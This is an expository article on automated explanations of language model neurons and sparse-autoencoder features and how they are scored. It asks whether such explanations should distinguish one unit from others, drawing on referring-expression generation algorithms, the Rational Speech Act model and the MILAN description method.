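# Explanations of model internals as referring expressions: must an explanation single out one unit?

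## Model units, their explanations and how the explanations are scored

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. It reads the text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. Interpretability researchers study these numbers to find out what a model represents and how it gets from input to output. One common approach is to take a single component, collect the texts on which its activation is high, and briefly describe what those texts have in common. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), a survey of this practice, gives "legal clauses" and "references to the 1980s" as examples. Since 2023, language models have written most of these descriptions and have usually graded them too.

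### Neurons and features

A unit is any component that gets its own explanation. The older kind is the neuron, which is part of a layer's feed-forward block. This block multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the list's original length. Each output of the nonlinear function is one neuron's activation. Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as firing on an input when its activation is positive.

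Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that each one fires on several kinds of text with nothing obvious in common, so no short phrase describes everything it fires on. The usual account is superposition, in which a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over a combination of neurons, so that every neuron takes part in many concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo the mixing. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the first. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, write it as two steps. An encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the original from that:

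$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, which Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, set out, training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of $f$:

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f\rVert_1$$

The penalty pushes most entries of $f$ to exactly zero. Each entry is a feature, and the full set of features is the SAE's dictionary. A feature fires on a token when its entry is above zero. Each feature also has a direction, the matching column of $W_{dec}$, which the feature contributes to the rebuilt activation. The SAE that Kim and colleagues examine turns 3,584 numbers into 16,384 features. In the SAEs used in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), fewer than 60 features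 fire at once.

Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept. In Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a public set of interpretability tools for the Gemma models, a feature is "essentially a detector" for something specific. Paulo and colleagues found that features get better explanations than neurons on average, but Han and colleagues point out that many features still fire on several distinct patterns.

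The drawback of the cleaner units is that there are so many of them. According to Kim and colleagues, a dictionary usually has between 16,384 and 262,144 features, and since every layer of a model can have its own SAE, a whole model can have millions. At five minutes a feature, one person working full time would need about eleven years to go through one dictionary of the larger size. Researchers who inspect features by hand typically stop at around a hundred.

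### From firing texts to an explanation

The automated procedure almost always has the same four steps. Researchers collect texts on which the unit fires, have an explainer summarise them, have a judge use the summary to predict firing on other texts, and compare the predictions with the real activations. The explainer and the judge are nearly always language models. Paulo and colleagues released their version as a software library called delphi, and a lot of later work builds on it or uses its scores.

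They ran ten million tokens of mostly web text through the model in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each feature fired and how strongly. In a dictionary of 131,000 features for Gemma 2 9b, about 30% fired no more than 200 times on this text, and half of those never fired.

The explainer, Llama 3.1 70b, then received 40 snippets of 32 tokens each for every feature. Markers surrounded the tokens on which the feature fired, and the strength of each firing was listed underneath. The explainer was told to describe concisely what the snippets have in common. EleutherAI, the research group that developed the library, illustrates the format with three snippets in which "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" are marked, and most people would answer "idioms". Real answers tend to be wordier. For a feature that fires in phrases like "forced to retreat" and "circle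 back", one begins "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change, often indicating a return". At 2024 prices, a million such explanations cost about $200.

How broad an explanation is depends on which snippets the explainer gets. Explainers given only the texts on which a feature fires most strongly wrote concise, specific explanations that missed the weaker firings. When the texts were sampled evenly from ten bands of firing strength, the explanations covered more of the feature's firings but were sometimes too general to capture a meaningful pattern.

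Most explanations and scores concern when a unit fires, but some features fire on texts that are hard to summarise. Paulo and colleagues found one such feature in Gemma 2 9b that makes the model produce words related to reputation. For features like this, they wrote explanations of the effect on the output and graded them with a separate score based on interventions.

### Simulation, detection and fuzzing

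The first widely used score came with the first attempt to explain a whole language model's neurons. In May 2023 Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, and then grade its own explanations by simulation. In simulation the judge gets the explanation and a text, without the activations, and predicts for every token how strongly the neuron fires. The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions $\hat{a}_t$ and the real activations $a_t$ over all tokens in the test set:

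$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means that they are no help.

Most of the scores were low. OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average of 0.160 for 400 neurons from the same release. Leo Gao, one of the original team, noticed during the project that the explanations were overly broad. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later applied a stricter test, which requires a neuron to fire on all and only the texts that mention the concept in its explanation. It found high error rates even for the explanations GPT-4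 was most confident in.

Other groups applied the same loop to SAE features, where simulation became too expensive. Paulo and colleagues estimated that simulating 100,000 features token by token with Llama 70b as the judge would cost $18,700, compared with $588 for the score they call detection. They also objected to simulation in principle, arguing that because an SAE feature is inactive on nearly all text, an explanation should first be judged by whether it distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't.

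In detection scoring, a judge reads the explanation and a mixed batch of texts, and says for each text whether the feature fires anywhere in it. Suppose the feature fires in 10 of the texts and not in the other 10, and the judge accepts 9 of the first group and rejects 8 of the second. The judge is right on 17 of 20 texts, which gives a score of 0.85, while guessing would average 0.5. Rejecting a text where the feature fires suggests that the explanation is too narrow, and accepting one where it doesn't suggests that the explanation is too broad. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad for this feature, and "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow.

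Plain accuracy is misleading when a batch has more of one kind of text than the other. EleutherAI used 50 firing texts and 20 silent ones, so a judge that accepted every text would be right 71% of the time. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on firing and silent texts. A judge that accepts everything then scores 0.5, while the example above still scores (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85. Other studies have the judge give a confidence score for each text and report the AUROC, the probability that a random firing text gets a higher score than a random silent one. Random guessing also gives an AUROC of 0.5.

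Fuzzing tests an explanation at the level of single tokens. The judge sees texts with some tokens marked and has to say whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. In some texts the marked tokens are those on which the feature fired, and in the others they are different tokens. An explanation that gets the word right but the context wrong can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues advise using both.

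In one of their examples, the explanation "Third-person singular feminine pronouns and nouns indicating female presence" scores 0.95 on detection and 0.88 on fuzzing. A long, unfocused explanation that begins with nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts" scores 0.68 on detection and 0.56 on fuzzing. Human ratings of 81 explanations agreed moderately well with the scores, with rank correlations of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

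### Explainers and judges in 2026

Much of this work in 2026 still uses cheap or fairly old models. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini as explainers and Gemini Flash as the judge. Kim and colleagues compare explanations from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with Llama judging all three. In *ScopeSAE* (2026), GPT-4o both describes each feature and grades the description, and human annotators check the grades. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses Qwen as the explainer and Mistral as the judge, then swaps them, so that neither model grades its own explanations. Cost is presumably one reason for these choices. Another may be that Paulo and colleagues saw little gain in score when they replaced Llama with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the explainer.

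Explainers that run experiments use stronger models. Han and colleagues use GPT-5 to propose several explanations for a feature, write test sentences for each, measure whether the feature fires on them, and revise. For one feature of the model Qwen3-4b, the public site Neuronpedia had a one-pass explanation that described English negative contractions with "n't". In fact, the feature fired on "can't" but not on "won't" or "don't". *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) reports similar gains over one-pass explanations. A newer method uses no texts and passes a feature's direction directly to a natural language autoencoder, a tool that puts activations into words. Neuronpedia has tried this and sometimes got reasonable labels.

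The scores warrant some caution. When van der Ben and colleagues drew a new sample of firing texts from the same corpus, the ten features with the best detection scores had no reliable overlap with the ten best from the previous sample. Detection was still the most stable of the four scores they compared. Fuzzing was unreliable under every change they tried, including rewording the explanation.

Chen found another weakness of fuzzing in the test data stored on Neuronpedia, where snippets are usually cut so that the strongest firing falls on the middle token. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979 on marks that Chen reconstructed from the code. The language models that had served as judges reached 0.838. Detection shows the judge no marks, so this shortcut is not available there.

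### True of one unit, and of others

Better test data would make the scores steadier, but every score described so far is still computed for one unit at a time. Suppose a larger dictionary replaces the "stop" feature with two features, one that fires on "stop" after "don't" and one that fires on "stop" after "won't". Splits like this are common in SAEs. An explainer might well give both features the same explanation, "the word 'stop' after a negative contraction".

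When that explanation is scored by detection, both features get a score close to 1. For each feature, all ten texts on which it fires fit the explanation. The ten texts on which it is silent are drawn at random from the web, on topics such as mortgage rates or football, and hardly any of them contain the word "stop", let alone after a contraction. The judge therefore sorts nearly all the texts correctly. Someone who has only the explanation cannot tell which of the two features it belongs to. EleutherAI recognized part of this problem in 2024, when it called randomly drawn counterexamples a weak signal for precision.

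McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, states that an explanation may correctly describe what a feature responds to and still fail to identify the feature, because other features fit the same explanation. The paper finds many such shared explanations in a set of labels written by people. Everyday descriptions often have to pick out one thing as well as be true of it. When two dogs are in view, "the dog" is true of both, so a speaker who means one of them says "the black dog". Whether an explanation should also distinguish its unit from a stated set of others is a separate question from whether it predicts when the unit fires.

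## Distinguishing descriptions and the algorithms that find them

Programs that write text constantly face the problem of the two dogs. A travel-advice program has to make clear which flight it is referring to, and a robot that assembles toys with a person has to make clear which bolt. Researchers call this task referring expression generation. Krahmer and van Deemter, in *Computational Generation of Referring Expressions*, trace it to a program from 1972 and report that virtually every practical text-generating system has a component for it.

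In *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter (1994) defined the task in the narrow form that most later work has used. They asked which properties of a physical object a speaker should mention so that a hearer can pick it out. They set aside pronouns, abstract objects and phrases that do more than identify, such as "a dangerous and hungry shark".

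### Three conditions and four maxims

The definition starts from the context set, the things to which the hearer is currently attending. Everything in it except the referent belongs to the contrast set, and each member of the contrast set is a distractor. Objects have attributes such as colour, with values such as black, and an attribute together with its value is a property. A set of properties $L$ is a distinguishing description of the referent $r$ against the contrast set $C$ when two conditions hold:

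- C1: every property in $L$ is true of $r$.
- C2: for every distractor in $C$, at least one property in $L$ is false of it.

Suppose the referent is a small black dog, and the distractors are a large white dog and a small black cat. "The black dog" singles out the referent, because "black" rules out the white dog and "dog" rules out the cat. "The small dog" does too. "The small black animal" is true of the referent but also of the cat, so it meets C1 but fails C2.

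Condition C3 requires the hearer to know or easily perceive that C1 and C2 hold. A mechanic can't find a part by its manufacturer's name if the name is visible only after the part is disassembled. "The magenta plug" doesn't help someone who can't tell magenta from maroon. If a passenger tells a stranger on the bus to get off "one stop before I do," the description fits exactly one stop, but the stranger won't know which one until the passenger gets off, which is too late.

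None of this tells a speaker to leave anything out. "The small black dog" meets all three conditions as well as "the black dog" does. For an upper limit, Dale and Reiter turned to the maxims of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975, and read them as rules for descriptions:

- Quality: the description is accurate.
- Quantity: it gives the hearer enough information to identify the referent, and no more.
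- Relevance: it leaves out any property that rules out no distractor.
- Manner: it is short whenever possible.

They added a rule of their own, to prefer everyday words, so a speaker calls a lone pit bull "the dog" unless the breed matters. The upper limit exists because hearers look for a reason behind extra words. In a room with one table, "sit by the brown wooden table" suggests that the colour and the wood are important. If they aren't, the description misleads the hearer even though it is true.

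In *The Role of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, Dale and Reiter later stopped treating the maxims as instructions. A system that aims to identify something adds information until it succeeds, and then has no reason to add more. Its descriptions follow a loose reading of the maxims without a rule enforcing them. The usual explainer for model units only has to summarise, so on this account there is no particular reason to expect its explanations to single out their units.

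### Why the shortest description is hard to find

Each property of the referent rules out some of the distractors. If $\mathrm{RulesOut}(p)$ is the set of distractors of which property $p$ is false, condition C2 becomes

$$\bigcup_{p \in L} \mathrm{RulesOut}(p) = C$$

Choosing properties of the referent that together rule out every distractor is a set-cover problem, in which one must choose, from a collection of sets, some that together contain every element. It is easy to check whether a cover exists by using all the referent's properties at once, a procedure that van Deemter (2016), in *Computational Models of Referring*, calls the Total Reference Algorithm. If the full list fails to rule out a distractor, no shorter list of those properties can rule it out.

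Finding the smallest cover is much harder. It is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and the known exact methods can take exponential time in the worst case. The shortest distinguishing description is a smallest cover, so programs and speakers may not be able to follow "be short" literally in the time they have.

### Four algorithms

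Dale and Reiter compared four algorithms for finding a description, which differ in how strictly they require it to be short. The algorithms' running time depends on the number of properties known to be true of the referent ($n_a$), the number of distractors ($n_d$), and the number of properties in the finished description ($n_l$).

Full Brevity takes the maxim literally. It tries every single property, then every pair, then every triple, and stops at the first combination that works. The number of combinations it may have to check is

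$$\sum_{i=1}^{n_l} \frac{n_a!}{i!\,(n_a-i)!}$$

There are 175 combinations when 10 properties are known and the description needs three of them, and more than two million when 50 are known and it needs five.

The Greedy Heuristic builds the description one property at a time. At each step it adds whichever property rules out the most remaining distractors, and it never takes a property back. This is fast, but the result can be longer than necessary, as Dale and Reiter show with seven cups:

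| Cup | Size | Colour | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (referent) | large | red | plastic |
| 2 | small | red | plastic |
| 3 | small | red | paper |
| 4 | medium | red | paper |
| 5 | large | green | paper |
| 6 | large | blue | paper |
| 7 | large | blue | plastic |

"Plastic" rules out four cups (3, 4, 5 and 6), while "large" and "red" rule out three each, so the heuristic starts with "plastic". Cups 2 and 7 remain. Only "large" rules out cup 2 and only "red" rules out cup 7, so the heuristic adds both and produces "the large red plastic cup". But "the large red cup" would have been enough, because "large" rules out cups 2, 3 and 4, and "red" rules out cups 5, 6 and 7.

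Local Brevity revises a finished description, such as the greedy one. It drops unnecessary properties and, where possible, replaces several properties with a single new one and uses everyday words. Here it would drop "plastic" and produce the shortest description. In other cases it can stop before reaching the shortest description, because it makes only one such change at a time.

The Incremental Algorithm, which Dale and Reiter recommended, goes through the attributes in a fixed preference order, such as colour, then size, then material. It adds any property that rules out at least one remaining distractor, without searching for the best one. It stops when no distractors remain, and adds a noun if the description lacks one. The noun is an everyday word like "dog" unless a more specific one, like "chihuahua", rules out more distractors. With the order colour, size, material, the algorithm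 describes the referent as "the large red cup". If material comes first, it produces the same three-property description as the Greedy Heuristic.

| Algorithm | Approximate running time | Can it include an unnecessary property? |
|---|---|---|
| Full Brevity | $n_a^{n_l}$ | no |
| Greedy Heuristic | $n_a\,n_d\,n_l$ | yes |
| Local Brevity | $n_a\,n_d\,n_l$ | no |
| Incremental Algorithm | $n_d\,n_l$ | yes |

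Suppose a referent has 20 known properties and 50 distractors, and the description uses four properties. The Greedy Heuristic then takes about 4,000 steps, and the Incremental Algorithm takes about 200.

The case for the Incremental Algorithm was that it is fast and that, like people, it can include unnecessary properties. Shown a white bird, a black cup and a white cup, people tend to say "the white bird" where "the bird" would do. Eye-tracking experiments suggest that this is partly because speakers start talking before they have looked at all the distractors and can't take a word back.

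The algorithm can also fail to find a distinguishing description when one exists. In an example from van Deemter, Philips bought desks a, b and e, while Apple bought desks a, c, d and f. Only a and b are brown. The referent is desk a, and the buyer comes before colour in the preference order. For each attribute, the algorithm takes the one value that rules out the most distractors, so it first chooses "bought by Philips", which leaves b and e as distractors. "Brown" removes e, but nothing removes b, although "the brown desk bought by Apple" would have worked. The algorithm fails because desk a has two values for one attribute. A unit that fires on both English and French text likewise has two values for language. Van Deemter proves that this failure disappears if the order ranks individual properties instead of whole attributes.

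### The TUNA test

Dale and Reiter based their recommendation on a reading of the psychological literature and did not test it. Van Deemter, Gatt and colleagues tested it in *Generation of Referring Expressions* (2012), using a collection of descriptions called TUNA. Sixty people, working online, each saw 38 displays with one or two targets in red borders among six distractors. About half the displays showed furniture that varied in type, colour, size and orientation. The rest showed black-and-white photographs of men who differed in features such as beards, glasses and hair. Participants typed descriptions of the targets for what they believed was a program that would find them. The researchers had designed each display around a known shortest description, and the algorithms worked from a table of the same objects.

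The measure was similarity to what people wrote. If $D_H$ is the set of attributes in the human description and $D_A$ the set in the algorithm's, the Dice score is

$$\mathrm{Dice}(D_H, D_A) = \frac{2\,|D_H \cap D_A|}{|D_H| + |D_A|}$$

Suppose a person writes "the red chair facing forward" and an algorithm produces "the red chair". They share two attributes, type and colour, out of three and two, so the score is 4/5 = 0.8. A second measure was the percentage of exact matches. For displays with a single target, the results were:

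| Algorithm | Furniture: Dice | Furniture: exact | People: Dice | People: exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental, best order tested | 0.917 | 60.9% | 0.844 | 44.7% |
| Incremental, random choice | 0.840 | 31.4% | 0.598 | 11.4% |
| Incremental, worst order tested | 0.780 | 18.6% | 0.344 | 0% |
| Full Brevity | 0.841 | 39.1% | 0.764 | 34.1% |
| Greedy Heuristic | 0.829 | 37.2% | 0.693 | 8.3% |

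For both furniture and people, the Incremental Algorithm ranked first with a good preference order and last with a bad one. Good orders for furniture put colour first, as earlier psychological work would have predicted, but that work gave little guidance on how to rank attributes such as beards and glasses. The worst order for people was deliberately bad, since it began with suits and shirts, which participants hardly ever mentioned. But even among orders that began with the three most useful attributes (glasses, beard and hair), the share of exact matches ranged from 3.8% to 44.7%.

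Van Deemter and colleagues concluded that for an unfamiliar domain the Greedy Heuristic may be safer than an Incremental Algorithm with an untried order. They were also unconvinced that speed was a good reason to prefer the Incremental Algorithm, because the running times of both algorithms grow only polynomially. Even Full Brevity's running time grows polynomially if one assumes that no description has more than, say, a hundred properties.

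Krahmer, Koolen and Theune (2012) replied in *Is It That Difficult to Find a Good Preference Order* by testing how many human descriptions one needs to find a decent preference order. They drew random samples of TUNA descriptions, ranked the attributes by how often each sample mentioned them, and ran the algorithm with the resulting order on other displays. For furniture, five descriptions gave a Dice score of 0.829 and 55.3% exact matches, the same as all 165 available descriptions. For people, the Dice score rose from 0.519 with one description to 0.682 with ten and 0.724 with all 136, while exact matches rose from 7.4% to 21.1% and then 31.6%.

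Van Deemter objects in his book that reaching the algorithm's own ceiling with a few examples does not show that it beats its competitors. This objection is fair for the people domain, where Full Brevity had scored 0.764 on one set of descriptions and 0.642 on another, so a score of 0.682 on a third set is weak evidence either way. Still, the original test gives the reply some support. In a separate sample that van Deemter and colleagues used for planning, people mentioned beards most often, then glasses, then hair. The version of the algorithm that used this order for its first three attributes scored 0.822, significantly better than Full Brevity.

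A preference order is worth having if somebody has collected descriptions from people who were trying to tell the objects apart. The labels people have written for model units don't meet this condition, because the labelers were describing one unit at a time.

### Carrying the definition over to units

We can apply the definition to units by taking a feature as the referent and a few other features as the contrast set. The four features below are invented, but McCann's set of human labels contains both "plural nouns" and "plural animate nouns", and one annotator's note on a "plural nouns" feature reads "multiple languages". A feature counts as "plural" here if it fires only on plural words, and the other properties are defined the same way.

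| Feature | Number | Animacy | Language | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 (target) | plural | animate | English only | 12 |
| f2 | plural | animate | several | 12 |
| f3 | plural | inanimate | English only | 12 |
| f4 | singular | animate | English only | 12 |

So f1 fires on "dogs" and "teachers", f2 also fires on the French "chiens", f3 fires on "tables", and f4 fires on "dog".

The explanation "plural nouns" is true of f1, so it meets C1. But it rules out only f4, since f2 and f3 also fire on plural nouns. "Plural animate nouns" also rules out f3 but leaves f2. Each distractor differs from f1 in exactly one property, so a distinguishing description needs all three properties, as in "plural animate nouns, in English only". All four algorithms return these three properties, whatever the preference order. "Nouns" rules out nothing and is included for the same reason as "cup" in "the large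 red cup".

We can now add f5, which fires on exactly the same words as f1 and has the same effect on the model's output, but sits in layer 13. Even when the Total Reference Algorithm combines all the properties of f1's behaviour, they don't rule out f5, so no description of behaviour can satisfy C2. Van Deemter calls an object a satellite of the referent if it has every property that the referent has, and with respect to behaviour, f1 and f5 are satellites of each other. Exact duplicates are an idealisation, but the same problem arises whenever two features are alike in every respect that the explainer can put into words.

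One way to distinguish f1 from f5 is to mention the layer. Dale and Reiter separate information that discriminates between objects in view from information that directs the hearer's attention to the right place, such as "in the equipment rack" in "the black power supply in the equipment rack". "In layer 12" could likewise limit the context set to features of that layer, so f5 would no longer be a distractor. But the layer only locates the feature and doesn't describe what it does. Adding a feature number would identify f1 without any explanation. The alternative is to say that the description fits both features. Dale and Reiter suggest that an algorithm with no distinguishing description could fall back on "one of the Xs", which here would be "one of two features for plural animate nouns in English".

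### Where the comparison strains

The cups and the furniture came with complete tables of properties, but units don't. Even the list for the photographs was incomplete, because participants mentioned properties that the researchers had not listed, such as a man looking serious. An explainer has to propose "animate" before it can test whether "animate" separates f1 from f3, so if it finds no distinguishing description, it may simply not have proposed the right property.

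An algorithm that describes a model's units also has to find out which units have which properties. Van Deemter points out that the classic task assumes this is obvious to everyone involved. For a dictionary of 16,384 features, a table of 20 candidate properties would have about 328,000 entries, and filling in each one would mean examining texts on which the feature fires. The difference in running time between the Greedy Heuristic and the Incremental Algorithm hardly matters compared with that work.

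Whether an explainer can single out a feature also depends on the kind of properties it can use. "Plural", "animate" and "English only" all narrow the range of words on which a feature fires. Of these, f2 has only the first two, while f1 has all three. Every narrowing property of f2 is therefore also true of f1, which makes f1 a satellite of f2. An explainer restricted to narrowing properties could single out f1 but never f2. To single out f2, it would have to say how far the firing extends, as the note "multiple languages" does.

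The classic algorithms also need properties that are either true or false, but features fire to varying degrees. Suppose f1 has an average activation of 8 on English plural animate nouns and 0.5 on French ones. If any activation above zero counts as firing, f1 is not "English only", and the description that singled it out is false. If the cut-off is 1, the description is true. For heights, Krahmer and van Deemter describe storing the numbers and comparing them, so that a man of 180 cm is "the tallest man" if the others are shorter. Researchers could likewise describe a feature as firing most strongly on English, though this may stop being true when the contrast set changes.

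Sometimes, also, no short phrase fits exactly. Krahmer and van Deemter give the example of a forecaster describing the part of Scotland where the temperature will fall below zero. "The Highlands" is only roughly right, and its success as a description is a matter of degree. Explanations of units are probably more like "the Highlands" than like "the large red cup".

C3 is the hardest condition to carry over to model internals. Hearers in the classic task can look at the cups, and Dale and Reiter's system, which wrote help texts for electronic machinery, assumed that the user could see every property it mentioned. But nobody can see a unit fire without running the model. A person who reads "plural animate nouns, in English only" does not know what the thousands of other units do, and so cannot tell whether C2 holds.

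A practical substitute is to show the reader one text on which f1 fires and one on which only f2 fires, and ask which text fits the explanation. The reader doesn't need to know anything about f2, only how to recognise English, plurals and animate nouns. This test can still fail in the way that "magenta" did. Two readers who disagree about whether "committees" is an animate noun will sort some texts differently, so at least one reader's sorting won't match the feature's activations.

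## Informativeness: how much an explanation should say

Under the classic definition of a distinguishing description, a description that fits one other unit fails just as one that fits a thousand others does, and extra words carry no penalty. In 2012 Michael Frank and Noah Goodman proposed a model of communication that measures how much a hearer learns from a description. Later versions weigh this against the effort of saying it.

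### The Rational Speech Act model

The model consists of simulated speakers and listeners who reason about each other. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, present it in three layers. At the bottom is a literal listener, who takes a description $u$ at face value. If $P(s)$ is the probability the listener gave to candidate $s$ beforehand, then afterwards it is

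$$P_{L_0}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot [\![u]\!](s)$$

Here $[\![u]\!](s)$ is 1 if the description $u$ is true of $s$ and 0 if it is false, and $\propto$ means that we rescale the results to add up to 1. A listener who starts with no preference divides the probability equally among the candidates that fit the description.

The speaker wants this listener to arrive at the referent $s$, and scores each possible description by its utility:

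$$U(u;s) = \log P_{L_0}(s \mid u) - \mathrm{cost}(u), \qquad P_{S_1}(u \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\alpha\, U(u;s)\big)$$

The cost can be anything that makes a description burdensome, such as its length. The number $\alpha$ sets how strictly the speaker maximises. When it is very large, the speaker always picks the best description, and when it is small, the speaker only slightly favours better ones. A false description gives the referent a probability of zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity, so the speaker never uses one, however short. Scontras and colleagues therefore read the formula as a numerical version of Grice's maxims in which truth comes first.

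The third layer is a pragmatic listener, who asks what the speaker must have meant in order to choose these words:

$$P_{L_1}(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\cdot P_{S_1}(u \mid s)$$

### When the generic label wins

Suppose that unit a fires only on English plural animate nouns, unit b on plural animate nouns in several languages, and unit c on plural nouns of every kind. A speaker who wants to pick out a has three true labels to choose from, and each word costs $k$:

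| Label | Units it fits | Literal listener's probability for a | Utility for a |
|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | a, b, c | 1/3 | −1.10 − 2k |
| "plural animate nouns" | a, b | 1/2 | −0.69 − 3k |
| "English plural animate nouns" | a | 1 | −4k |

The four-word label, which is the most specific, beats "plural nouns" when $2k < \ln 3$, or $k$ below about 0.55. Above that, "plural nouns" is better. The middle label is never the best choice for a, because it beats "plural nouns" only when $k$ is below 0.41 and beats the four-word label only when $k$ is above 0.69.

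The other two units have fewer options. Only "plural nouns" is true of c. For b, "plural animate nouns" is worth the extra word when $k$ is below 0.41, so the three units get three different labels in that range. When $k$ is between 0.41 and 0.55, b and c share "plural nouns", and above 0.55, all three units share it.

This speaker knows all three units and is trying to tell them apart, yet still gives the same label to more than one, so pressure for short labels can be enough to cause a collision. Real explainers are under some of this pressure. Paulo and colleagues, for instance, asked theirs to be concise. Explainers also usually see the texts of only one unit, so their task gives them no reason to distinguish it from others. But the more units a short label fits, the more a longer one helps. If "plural nouns" fitted 100 units and two extra words singled out unit a, the speaker would prefer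 the longer label up to a penalty of 2.3 per word.

A pragmatic listener can partly make up for an underinformative label. Suppose that longer labels carry no penalty and $\alpha$ is 1. The speaker then uses the three labels for a with probabilities 0.18, 0.27 and 0.55, uses the first two for b with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and always says "plural nouns" for c. On reading "plural nouns", the pragmatic listener gives c a probability of 0.63, b 0.25 and a 0.11, where the literal listener would give each a third. But this inference is sound only if the speaker knew about the other units and could have said more. A reader who draws it from an ordinary explainer's label wrongly assumes that the explainer compared the units.

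### MILAN and pointwise mutual information

One explainer from before the current generation has an objective much like this speaker's. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built a program called MILAN to describe neurons in networks that process images. It represents a neuron by a set $E$ of the 15 images on which the neuron fires most strongly, with the responsible regions highlighted. It then looks for the description $d$ that maximises

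$$\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The first term uses the probability that a person who saw $E$ would write $d$. The second uses the probability that a person would write $d$ about an arbitrary neuron. The difference is the pointwise mutual information of $d$ and $E$. "Objects" may be a natural description of $E$, but people would write it about many neurons, so subtracting the second term lowers its score.

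Bayes' rule shows what this has to do with a listener. Since $p(d \mid E)\,p(E) = p(E \mid d)\,p(d)$, dividing and taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d) = \log p(E \mid d) - \log p(E)$$

The right-hand side is how much reading $d$ raises the log probability that a listener gives to $E$. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) defines a text's information content in the same way. Since $\log p(E)$ is fixed for any one neuron, the highest-scoring description is the one from which a listener is most likely to recover $E$. The Rational Speech Act speaker has the same aim when extra words carry no penalty, but MILAN's listener takes into account how people tend to describe things as well as which descriptions are true.

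The equality has a condition attached. The term $p(d)$ has to be the true average over all the units that the listener might consider:

$$p(d) = \sum_j p(E_j)\,p(d \mid E_j)$$

This sum is the only place where the other units come in. Suppose that people who see the top examples of unit a write the three labels with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For b the probabilities are 0.7, 0.3 and 0, and for c people always write "plural nouns". If the three units are equally likely, the scores for a are:

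| Label | p(d given E) | p(d) | Pointwise mutual information | Listener's probability for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 0.6 | 0.77 | −0.25 | 0.26 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| "English plural animate nouns" | 0.1 | 0.03 | 1.10 | 1 |

A program that chose the label people are most likely to write would produce "plural nouns". If it chose by pointwise mutual information instead, it would produce the label that only unit a can have.

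The working version of MILAN departs from this in two ways. First, Hernandez and colleagues estimated $p(d)$ with a small language model instead of averaging over the units of the network they were describing. They trained the model on human descriptions of about 20,000 units from seven vision models, with three people describing each unit. The estimate measures how common a wording is in that collection, so a phrase that is rare there can score well even if it fits fifty neurons in the network being described.

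Second, they turned the second term down. At full strength it produced clumsy text, because it penalises common words such as "the". They therefore used

$$\mathrm{wpmi}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d), \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

and applied it only to rerank 50 candidates that were already likely given $E$. One can rewrite the weighted score as $\mathrm{pmi}(d;E) + (1-\lambda)\log p(d)$, which is the listener's gain minus a cost of $-0.8 \log p(d)$. So the weighting brings a cost back in, this time on unusual wording instead of length. In the example above it reverses the result. With $\lambda$ at 0.2 the three labels score −0.46, −0.88 and −1.62, so "plural nouns" wins, and the most specific label comes first only when $\lambda$ is above about 0.61.

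Even this weak correction helped. Hernandez and colleagues compared it with choosing the most likely description, using four networks they had left out of training. Agreement with human descriptions, measured by a score for similarity in meaning called BERTScore, rose from 0.34 to 0.38, 0.31 to 0.37, 0.27 to 0.35 and 0.30 to 0.31. However, people had described one neuron at a time, so agreeing with them doesn't show that a description singles out its neuron. MILAN's descriptions were also shorter than the human ones, averaging 2.7 words compared with 4.5, and used about 1,000 different words compared with 4,600.

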